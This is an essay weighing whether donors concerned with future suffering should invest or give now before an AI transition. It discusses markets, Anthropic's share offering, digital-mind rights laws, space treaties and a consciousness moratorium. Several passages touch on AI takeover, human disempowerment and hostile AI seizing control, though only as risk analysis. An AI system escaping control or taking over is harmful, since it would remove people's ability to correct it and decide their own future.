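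Rates have risen since then. The 30-year Treasury yield was 5.295% on 23 November, before inflation, about 0.6 percentage points higher than a year earlier (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). Investors may be starting to expect rapid growth, but there are more ordinary explanations. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* attributes the rise to heavy borrowing by technology companies. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes it to government deficits, because long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November.

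Interest rates did fall in October because investors rushed from AI shares into government bonds, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI fallout* (2026). Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026) reports that the 30-year rate fell by 0.10 points on 15 October despite two bad inflation reports.

News of AI progress seems to lower interest rates too. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

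On the simplest reading, investors lowered their forecasts of growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Or they may have expected the gains from AI to go to wealthy people who save most of their income and buy safe bonds, or expected AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that rates rose by roughly 0.1 points around releases of models that anyone can download, but that the overall effect of open and closed releases was hard to distinguish from zero. A donor can't learn much about AI timelines from the bond market while economists disagree about which way it should move.

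Theory doesn't settle the question either. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that a race to own wealth before AI replaces workers could raise interest rates substantially. But in a later model by the same economist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, and shares return over 20 percentage points more than safe assets.

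In that second model, the choice of investment matters more than the decision to save. After ten years the economy would be 2.8 times as large. A fund's share of the economy would fall to about a third of its original level if the fund held safe bonds, and would about double if it earned 20% a year on stocks.

Shares are a risky way to get that return. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political limits on data centres. AI was not slowing down, and METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic on the day the Nasdaq fell. A fund that held chip shares as an emergency reserve would have had much less to spend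 just as the case for urgency grew stronger.

Some investors may buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their jobs or income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, models this behavior. In the model, demand for insurance makes AI shares expensive, which would lower savers' average return. Someone worried about suffering risks might still want the shares, since returns could rise along with the leverage to reduce those risks. But the shares would pay nothing if the companies or their owners lost control.

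### Whether owners would keep their wealth

In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024), Rudolf Laine argued against the idea that money won't matter after AGI. If AI can replace human labour, people can no longer get ahead by working, those who already own capital such as factories and data centres become more powerful, and society has less reason to care about everyone else. Laine meant this as a warning about human power. After an exchange with Laine, one reader reported that they both considered saving money to spend after AGI a bad strategy.

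In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain that as people accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and workers become more valuable. For example, a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. This has kept capital's share of income between 20% and 40% in rich countries. If robots could use the hammers, extra capital would stay productive, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. Wealth would then go increasingly to those who started out richest, saved the most and found ways to commit themselves to saving.

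This may favour patient funds, and Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending charitable trusts to own a growing share. The American rule that foundations must spend about 5% of their assets a year would hardly restrain them, since a foundation earning 30% could spend 5% at the start of each year and still grow by about 24%. But the richest investors may get better returns than a small fund, because they can buy into private companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that anyone trying to catch up should take unusually large risks, and warn that most who try will go bust. That risk makes the advice poor for a fund that pays for most of the work on a neglected problem.

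The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour. If people remained essential for some tasks, wages for those tasks would rise sharply, and capital's share might even fall. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates this question from others that the argument combines, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

Governments may take some of the new wealth. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies, and Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included taxes on AI use and national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances, and preferably worldwide. They also discuss making rich individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, so that the fortunes of the most determined savers don't outgrow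 everyone else's. A strict version of that rule, applied to foundations, would rule out most patient funds. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the main proposals for sharing income after AGI but leaves aside how governments would raise the money, which matters most to a saver.

If a government took a fifth of every AI company's shares for a public fund, it would cost a saver about 2.2% a year over ten years, more than 40 times the highest figure Michael Dickens used for expropriation. But if the saver's investments had grown tenfold, they would still be worth eight times their original value, and other private investors would have lost the same proportion. Taxes on this scale would do much less to weaken the case for saving than a total loss would.

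Taxes on capital may also be hard to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years at a 5% return, or seven months at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore think taxing capital would need more international cooperation than it does now, while the country that attracted the most capital might soon be too powerful for others to pressure.

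Outright seizure of wealth has been rare in rich countries, though Russian investors and the owners of English chantries lost everything. An AI transition could bring less obvious forms of seizure. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* contrasts violent revolution with a kingdom in which some nobles make the laws so complicated that others lose their wealth by due process. The modern equivalent might be an AI company that moved its best systems into a new subsidiary, leaving a fund with all its shares in the original company but very little of value.

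Money would lose its influence most completely if people no longer controlled AI systems. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a case in which growth accelerates but the proceeds go to the AI itself, and people get none of the benefit. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control without an AI uprising. They might enter the transition owning all the capital and still lose their position in a competitive economy where AI does the work and makes the decisions.

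For suffering reducers, an AI transition would be the worst time for money to lose its influence, because in some of the most dangerous futures, AI systems with alien or spiteful aims have taken control. Savings can't pay for help in those futures, and they can pay for prevention only if donors spend them beforehand.

### What the money would still buy

In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which discusses early-stage research, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the most ambitious case for saving. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think a donor who takes this prospect seriously might earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing. AI workers could then do research that nobody can hire enough people to do today, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions would find extraordinary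 bargains. On this view, donors should do most of their spending during the explosion rather than treat AGI as a deadline.

According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30–50%, because most future donors who expect rapid AI progress already hold AI shares, and their wealth will grow just as fast. A billion dollars might be half of this year's philanthropic funding, but if it grew tenfold while other donors' yearly giving reached a trillion dollars, it would equal 1% of that giving.

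Whether that matters depends on what the donor wants to buy. If a $10 million fund grows tenfold while the world's wealth grows thirtyfold, the fund's share of world wealth falls by two-thirds. The table shows what the fund could then buy at some invented prices.

| Purchase | Price after the transition | Amount the fund can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Research done by AI | A fifth of today's | 50 times as much |
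| The time of an experienced person | 3 times today's | 3.3 times as much |
| Anything that goes to the highest bidder | 30 times today's | A third as much |

With ten times the money, the fund can buy more research than today as long as the price of research rises less than tenfold. If the price falls, it can buy more than ten times as much. Fifty times as much research wouldn't prevent fifty times as much suffering, though. If each doubling does the same amount of good, a fiftyfold increase does between five and six times as much good as one doubling. Other people can also buy the cheaper research, including research on how to make more effective threats. A fund that wants to outbid companies for influence over a law is worse off than before, despite having ten times the money.

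These results also depend on whether the fund keeps its money and whether the important decisions are still open. If the chances are 60% and 30% respectively, the tenfold growth is worth $10\times0.6\times0.3=1.8$ times the original money at today's prices. That becomes 9 times if the money buys research at a fifth of today's price, and 0.06 times if it buys influence at 30 times today's price.

These figures can replace the guess that savings keep half their value. If advanced AI has a 26% chance of arriving in the coming year and savings return 5%, a donor who wants to buy research should wait unless leverage will fall by more than 69%, while a donor who wants to buy influence should spend now unless leverage will grow by at least 26%. This is true even if both donors have the same forecasts and the same concern for suffering.

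Carol N also objects that people may have little influence left by the time AI can run a foundation, and that new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust. MacAskill shares part of this worry. The podcast raises the possibility that good philanthropy depends on learning from events one after another, which more AI labour could not speed up. That would be a serious problem for suffering risks, where a small fund would have to learn to spend ten times its old budget during the months when mistakes could do the most damage.

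Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called MacAskill's position on saving money for the intelligence explosion "bonkers". He argued that by then either everyone will have died or lost control, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. A reader of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replied that MacAskill cares most about how good the future is if humanity survives. Waiting for the explosion might give someone with that aim a clearer view of what to influence.

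People who want to prevent suffering are in a similar position, because they also care mainly about the long-term future. Mowshowitz's options leave out a future in which humanity survives, most donors think everything is going well, and AI companies create vast numbers of suffering minds. Money to prevent that suffering might still be scarce, and saving would be valuable if people could still change course. Mowshowitz's warning about lost control remains strong, since hostile AI would probably end the chance to change course if it took control.

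He also objects that investing in AI speeds up the danger. This objection applies most clearly when a donor buys newly issued shares, because the company can use that money to build AI. Buying existing shares from another investor mostly changes who owns them.

### The money from Anthropic's share offering

Until November 2026 Anthropic was private, and its staff could rarely sell their shares. On 19 November it went public in the largest share offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. According to Fortune, the price fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% higher than that.

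Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Before the offering, Forbes estimated that each held just over 1.8% of the company. On that estimate, the combined pledges would be worth about $175 billion at the first day's closing price, ignoring any new shares issued since. Many employees have also promised to donate shares.

Jeff Kaufman expected this in December 2025 and asked in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* whether to give more before the money arrived. In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. Someone with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Giving the second $100,000 now would raise this year's funding by 9%, while giving it next year would raise that year's funding by only 1%. Early money also helps a charity hire and train the people it will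 need to use the larger sums.

If each doubling of the charity's budget does the same amount of good, the saved $100,000 would have to grow to about $909,000 within a year to do as much good as giving it now. Hardly any investment could be expected to grow that much. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, that the offering might take years, or that its staff might support other causes. One reader gave a 50% chance that the company would never go public, but it went public less than a year later.

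*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* makes a related case to people who own shares in AI companies. Donors concerned with AI safety had tens of billions of dollars, but the field spent only hundreds of millions a year, so donations seemed likely to rise sharply once they could sell. Meanwhile, good projects were going without funding. The post argues that donations can compound too, since a charity that grows sooner can raise and use more money later. One reader compared AI company shares with publicly traded shares and found that an investment in Nvidia made partly with borrowed money had grown about 40-fold since January 2021, but acknowledged that the example was cherry-picked.

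Donors who want to influence AI take a further risk by holding on to a single company's shares. If a less careful company overtook Anthropic, donors might need their money most just as Anthropic's shares lost value. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way around the limits on selling. An employee would exchange the financial value of some shares for an outside donor's cash, which could go to charity immediately. By April 2025 Anthropic had shown little interest, and the public listing has made such swaps less necessary.

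The main counterargument is that donors will know more in a year. One reader illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose $1 for a donor's favourite project now is worth $1.70 for the same project next year. Because the donor might find something better by then, $1.40 to spend on anything next year might be just as good, so waiting would require a 40% return rather than 70%. Another reader had put money in a donor-advised fund and later decided that the best opportunities were ones such a fund couldn't support. Someone replied that this showed a drawback of putting off the decision, because the donor might have discovered those opportunities at the time if they had tried to choose a project straight away.

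The new money may not transform work on suffering risks, for several reasons. Pledges that aren't legally binding can lapse, and few people under 40 have given away tens of millions of dollars after a windfall. If Anthropic follows the common practice of barring staff from selling shares for about six months after going public, many donations won't arrive until mid-2027. Someone also has to decide where the money goes, and Julian Hazell of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

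Most donors will probably have other priorities too. A reader of the post on selling shares expected governments and new philanthropists to spend more on catastrophic risks but keep neglecting digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. Macroscopic Ventures may therefore be the most reliable way for money from Anthropic's shares to reach suffering-risk work, because it already cares about the problem and invested in the company early.

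On the other hand, a tiny share of the total could make a large difference. If Anthropic's shareholders gave away $10 billion a year and 0.1% of it went to reducing suffering risks, that would be $10 million a year, about eight times what the Center on Long-Term Risk and its parent charity budgeted annually for 2019 to 2021.

An unsure donor might think there is a 30% chance that funding for suffering risks grows tenfold next year and a 70% chance that it stays the same. If each doubling of funding does equal good, an extra dollar next year would do 73% as much good as one today, on average. A 37% return would therefore justify waiting, compared with the roughly ninefold growth needed in Kaufman's example. Giving early still looks better for a donor with ordinary investments, but by a much smaller margin.

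### Knowledge, reputation and relationships

Unlike money, what researchers know about bargaining between AI systems can't be taxed or lost in a stock-market crash. But if an AI system could reconstruct ten years of work on safe Pareto improvements in an afternoon, having done that work early would no longer be an advantage. The knowledge would be most valuable just before then, when companies were making decisions and AI couldn't yet answer the hard questions.

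Reputation is harder to produce quickly. An AI system might write an excellent proposal overnight, but an official who had never heard of the group sending it would still have to decide whether to trust it. This is one reason Carol N wants donors to fund organisations now. A reader of the post on selling shares argued that money is no longer the main shortage, and that good judgement and the ability to coordinate people compound more usefully than money. A trusted group could direct new billionaires to problems they would otherwise overlook. That would be particularly useful for suffering risks, which most of the new donors may never have considered.

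However, relationships can lose value much faster than money. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer assumed that influence over AI developers fades by about 25% a year. An engineer who would have listened might change jobs, and a trusted official might lose an election. If AI systems take over decisions inside companies and governments, contacts among the staff may be of little use even if everyone keeps their job.

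Money and trust also make each other more useful. Suppose the good a group can do is proportional to the square root of the product of its money and its trust, and it starts with one unit of each. If it invests all its money, which grows tenfold, and its trust halves through neglect, the good it can do rises to $\sqrt{10\times0.5}=2.2$. If it instead spends half the money on people who double its trust and invests the rest, the result is $\sqrt{5\times2}=3.2$. The second plan is about 40% better, and the percentage would be the same if the investments grew a hundredfold.

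## 2025–2026: Which decisions about future suffering could come after the AI transition

Money and trust that survive the AI transition can prevent suffering only if people still have something important to decide. They might have to decide how to treat digital minds (minds that run on computers), who may settle space and on what terms, and how powerful groups bargain once AI systems advise them or act for them. These decisions could affect far more beings than are alive today. But people or AI systems could make them during the transition, or even before it.

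### What people can leave to better AI

One argument for waiting is that AI safety is the only problem anyone needs to solve before superintelligence arrives, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other plans irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve everything else. Suffering reducers have reason to doubt the claim about misaligned superintelligence, because the suffering caused by an AI takeover might range from very little to an enormous amount.

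MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept the argument for waiting on some problems. They see little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences until later, although they want a few people to become experts on both beforehand.

Other problems come too early to leave until after the transition. A politician or company head might take over a country with the help of only moderately capable AI, and would then control the superintelligence that could otherwise have helped to undo the coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over by itself, since a takeover is easier with help from people who already have power.

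Sometimes the chance to deal with a problem comes before the problem does. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Officials and chief executives usually keep their jobs for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. Their decisions will depend partly on what they learned beforehand.

Early work can also improve the help that AI eventually gives. Preparing questions and data for AI assistants might bring useful answers a few months sooner, which could matter a lot during rapid change. Developers are also already choosing how their systems give advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to feel pressure to train AI systems to deny being sentient, whether or not they are. If a government later asked such systems whether AI can suffer, it would get the answer their developers had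 chosen, so suffering reducers can't safely leave that question to AI advisers.

MacAskill has told 80,000 Hours that he now takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. His case for saving money until the intelligence explosion is compatible with preparing now, because people can save money for better opportunities but can't put off negotiating a treaty.

### How people treat digital minds

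Societies will have to decide which minds companies may create and how they may treat those minds. Companies could cause vast suffering without malice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare digital minds with factory-farmed chickens, which are bred to reach market weight in about seven weeks. People slaughter more than 70 billion of these chickens a year. Copying a digital mind is much easier than raising a chicken, and the owners of AI systems would also profit from making them as productive as possible.

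Possible protections for AI systems include a right to be switched off, a ban on torture and the ability to refuse tasks. A company could restart a saved copy of a mind that had asked to stop, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest a right to leave a situation permanently. But badly chosen rights could do harm. If every copy of an AI system could vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the power. Rights could make an AI takeover easier, though they could also make it less tempting by giving AI systems a peaceful way to pursue their goals. Nobody knows enough yet to settle the details, which is a good reason to keep the decision open.

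Some American states are trying to settle now whether AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists nine states whose legislatures have passed or considered laws denying them at least one of these. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2, but it seems to have stalled. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), the legislator Cody Maynard says he hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September.

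None of the nine states' measures expires or requires a review of the science. Yet the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Many legislators mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and a law that expired after ten years would do that just as well. Legislators could also require a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed substantially.

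It is unclear how much these laws matter. The Regulatory Review compares them with a 1996 rule that barred the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its funds to promote gun control. The rule did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. But in *Digital minds governance*, a set of expert interviews, many interviewees expected the current bills to have little effect, although all 27 who discussed them had concerns.

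A later legislature can repeal a state law. Denying AI systems personhood also leaves room for protection, since animals are not legal persons and most countries still ban some kinds of cruelty to them. Missouri's bill would be a greater obstacle, because it declares AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law. An industry's dependence on minds that can't refuse to work may be the hardest thing to reverse.

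Donors disagree about how to influence the eventual decision. In a discussion of the Digital Sentience Fund, run by the philanthropic adviser Longview, one reader expected most recruits to the field to study whether today's AI systems are conscious, and thought this would have almost no effect on which minds self-replicating spacecraft eventually spread through the universe. Someone replied that politics will largely determine which minds people build in large numbers, so the best preparation would be a community with a reputation for good research, relationships with the people who will decide, and some basic norms about how humans and AI should treat each other.

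The reply is a good argument for capacity building, and the first reader admitted not knowing what to do instead. But researchers in a field that began with chatbot welfare might never study minds that someone creates in order to hurt them. Suffering reducers who want that studied will probably have to train some of the researchers themselves.

### Who settles space, and on what terms

Space could hold most of the minds that ever exist, and so most of the suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes from Earth could reach about 10 billion galaxies. Launching a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. The probes would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building.

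Launching probes to settle distant galaxies would be very hard to undo. If a government changed its mind a year after launching a probe at 99% of the speed of light, a radio message telling the probe to stop would take 99 years to catch up. Star systems also seem easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep them indefinitely. If the settlers ran simulations full of suffering minds, nobody on Earth could do much about it.

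The important decisions are therefore who may leave the Solar System and what rules they must follow. A country with a large enough lead could make those decisions alone. On Forethought's podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space.

A treaty could keep the decisions open for longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected in 2025 that governments would make major new agreements about space by around 2027. The last important one had lasted almost 60 years with little change. They suggest requiring broad international agreement before anyone sends a mission beyond the Solar System, and they think governments might accept this now because the issue gets little attention. People with better AI could then work out the terms of settlement before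 it began. The treaty would fail, though, if one country became powerful enough to ignore it.

So the case for waiting is much stronger for the detailed rules than for the treaty. A donor could pay for a few space lawyers now and leave questions about life in other galaxies until later.

### Bargains and threats between powerful groups

Advanced AI could let countries and companies make promises they can't break. For example, two countries could build a treaty into the AI systems that control their armies. AI negotiators could also exchange secrets, reach an agreement and then forget everything except its terms. Many conflicts might end peacefully as a result.

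The same technology would make threats more credible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a blackmailer could target a victim who cares about digital minds by creating such minds and torturing them. That makes people who want to reduce suffering obvious targets. A patient fund that became very rich and publicly committed itself to protecting digital minds might attract such threats, and would need a way to respond without rewarding them.

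Groups will probably keep bargaining long after the AI transition, but irrevocable commitments made earlier could limit what they can agree on. Work to prevent commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements therefore can't wait until after the transition.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of ending up with all the world's power, and values power in proportion to the square root of its share. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$ to it, compared with 0.2 for the gamble. Its rivals may be willing to accept a similar deal, but the eventual winner would have no reason to accept it after winning.

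Someone who only wants to reduce total suffering might see no difference between a fifth of the power and a one-in-five chance of all of it. They would care more about the other terms of the deal. Two rivals who both fear losing might agree now never to create suffering minds as a weapon, since each would give up very little by promising this. After one side has won, suffering reducers would have to persuade it to give something up without getting anything in return.

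### Whether the first winners would decide everything

All three sets of decisions could be settled at the same time if a small group gained lasting control during the transition. AI could remove two practical limits that, according to *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, have prevented this until now. Some places are hard to conquer, as Switzerland was because of the Alps, and central planners have never been able to predict and steer events well enough, which helped to bring down the Soviet Union.

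AI could also solve the problem of succession in dictatorships. Dictators need supporters, who can change their minds, and their heirs often want something different. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keeps replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Such a regime might keep the same policy on digital minds for as long as it lasted, and a donor who had saved money for a later debate would then have no debate to influence.

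Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, doubted that one sudden transition would decide so much. He thought trends in computer hardware and economic growth made very rapid change unlikely, and AI could take over gradually over decades or even centuries. Even fast progress, he thought, might be spread across an economy of AI systems. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly argued that predictions of rapid self-improvement rested on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

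The evidence from 2026 weakens Vinding's argument about speed, since METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a transition lasting centuries. His argument about concentration of power is stronger, because fast progress inside AI companies doesn't mean that one of them will end up in control, or that laws and armies will change equally quickly.

Anyone who wants to influence a single dominant AI system must also guess which one it will be. Vinding suggests that public values and institutions may be better targets, because they affect many AI systems and their owners.

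If he is right, more of the important decisions will come after advanced AI arrives, but they may be spread out rather than made at one recognisable moment. Societies might settle the treatment of digital minds through hundreds of small laws and company policies, much as they have with farm animals. Vinding also notes that lock-in can happen slowly. A fund that waited for one decisive vote could miss most of its chances, so it would do better to spend steadily during and after the transition.

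### When waiting would pay off

Saving for a later decision is justified only if that decision is still open when the money is spent. Suffering reducers must also still have their resources and the same aims, and their influence must not be far outweighed by everyone else's.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the decision is still open and, if it is, a 30% chance that the resources and aims have survived. Ignoring investment growth, a unit saved has a $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ chance of being useful. Waiting is therefore better only if later leverage is more than $1/0.12\approx8.3$ times today's.

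The second probability has to be the chance that resources survive given that the decision is open. Resources and open decisions are both more likely to survive in a world where power is still divided and laws still work. Suppose the decision has a 40% chance of being open, and resources have a 30% chance of surviving if it is open and a 5% chance if it is closed. The overall chance of survival is then 15%. A donor who multiplied 40% by 15% instead of 30% would conclude that leverage had to rise almost 17-fold, twice the correct figure.

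If competition means the saved money buys only a third as much influence as it would today, each unit of influence must prevent 25 times as much suffering for waiting to be worthwhile. Competition for influence over digital minds may already be growing. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026) reports that several state legislatures have taken a position, as has the Pope, whose encyclical on AI discusses consciousness. The newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* reported two new organisations in the field in early 2026 and a large expansion of research training.

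These newcomers may also do useful work that suffering reducers would otherwise have to fund. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces consciousness and intelligence. A small donor can wait for those results without funding them, but may have to fund research on digital minds as targets of blackmail.

The required rise in leverage also differs between decisions. It is 33-fold instead of 8.3-fold if early commitments leave only a 10% chance that the terms of bargaining are still open, and less than fivefold if a treaty gives the rules for settling other galaxies a 70% chance of staying open.

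### A moratorium that buys time

Some urgent work is valuable because it keeps a decision open. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Metzinger proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He wanted to prevent an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in experiences that a being would avoid if it could. The evolution of animals that can suffer was one such explosion.

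Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so they can't estimate how large the risk is. He therefore paired the ban with a duty to fund research. Depending on what researchers learned, the ban could end before 2050, be extended or be replaced with narrower rules.

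Metzinger began this research by looking for the necessary conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, for example, and have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, they could build advanced AI that was unable to suffer. Knowledge of this kind would make waiting worthwhile. The moratorium would also leave the final answer to people who knew more, unlike the American laws that deny AI consciousness.

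Metzinger saw that scientists trying to understand artificial suffering could be the first to create it. Vinding warned him that a precise account of suffering would also help malevolent people cause it more efficiently. Secrecy might reduce that risk, but it would make it harder for other researchers to check the results.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the proposal on the grounds that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. Even if his argument is sound, the ban might not work. A company could say that it was only building a useful assistant and didn't know whether the assistant could be conscious. A ban that allowed this excuse would miss most of the risk, but one that covered every system with some chance of being conscious might stop nearly all advanced AI development, which is much harder to get governments to accept. Countries that refused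 to join could also gain an economic lead. Metzinger noted that suffering might become profitable if it helped AI systems learn faster.

The moratorium would have other drawbacks. People who expect most digital minds to be happy would see decades of delay as a serious loss. A long ban might also delay AI systems that could help explain consciousness.

In 2025 the company Conscium published an open letter asking for responsible conduct in research that might lead to conscious machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest banning particular designs, such as simulations of living people made without their consent, and requiring that sentient systems be able to express their interests. Regulators could enforce some of these rules without agreeing on which systems are conscious.

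In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and again called for a pause in advanced AI development (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill. Its main concern is that companies could lose control of their systems, but a pause that worked would also give people working to reduce future suffering more time. Unlike Metzinger's proposal, a pause would not by itself make anyone use that time to study artificial suffering.

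Even a donor who wants to save most of their money has reason to pay for delay. Suppose a fund has 100 units, later leverage will be ten times today's, and the chances are again 40% and 30%. Saving everything is worth $100\times10\times0.4\times0.3=120$, compared with 100 for spending it all on ordinary direct work now. If the fund instead spends 10 units on keeping the decision open, raising the 40% chance to 50%, and saves the other 90, the total is $90\times10\times0.5\times0.3=135$.

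To be worth its cost, the campaign would only need to raise the chance from 40% to about 44.5%. A small fund is very unlikely to have that much effect on a worldwide ban on artificial consciousness. It might have a better chance of getting a clause about missions beyond the Solar System into a space treaty, because few experts work on space law and no large industry yet depends on such missions.
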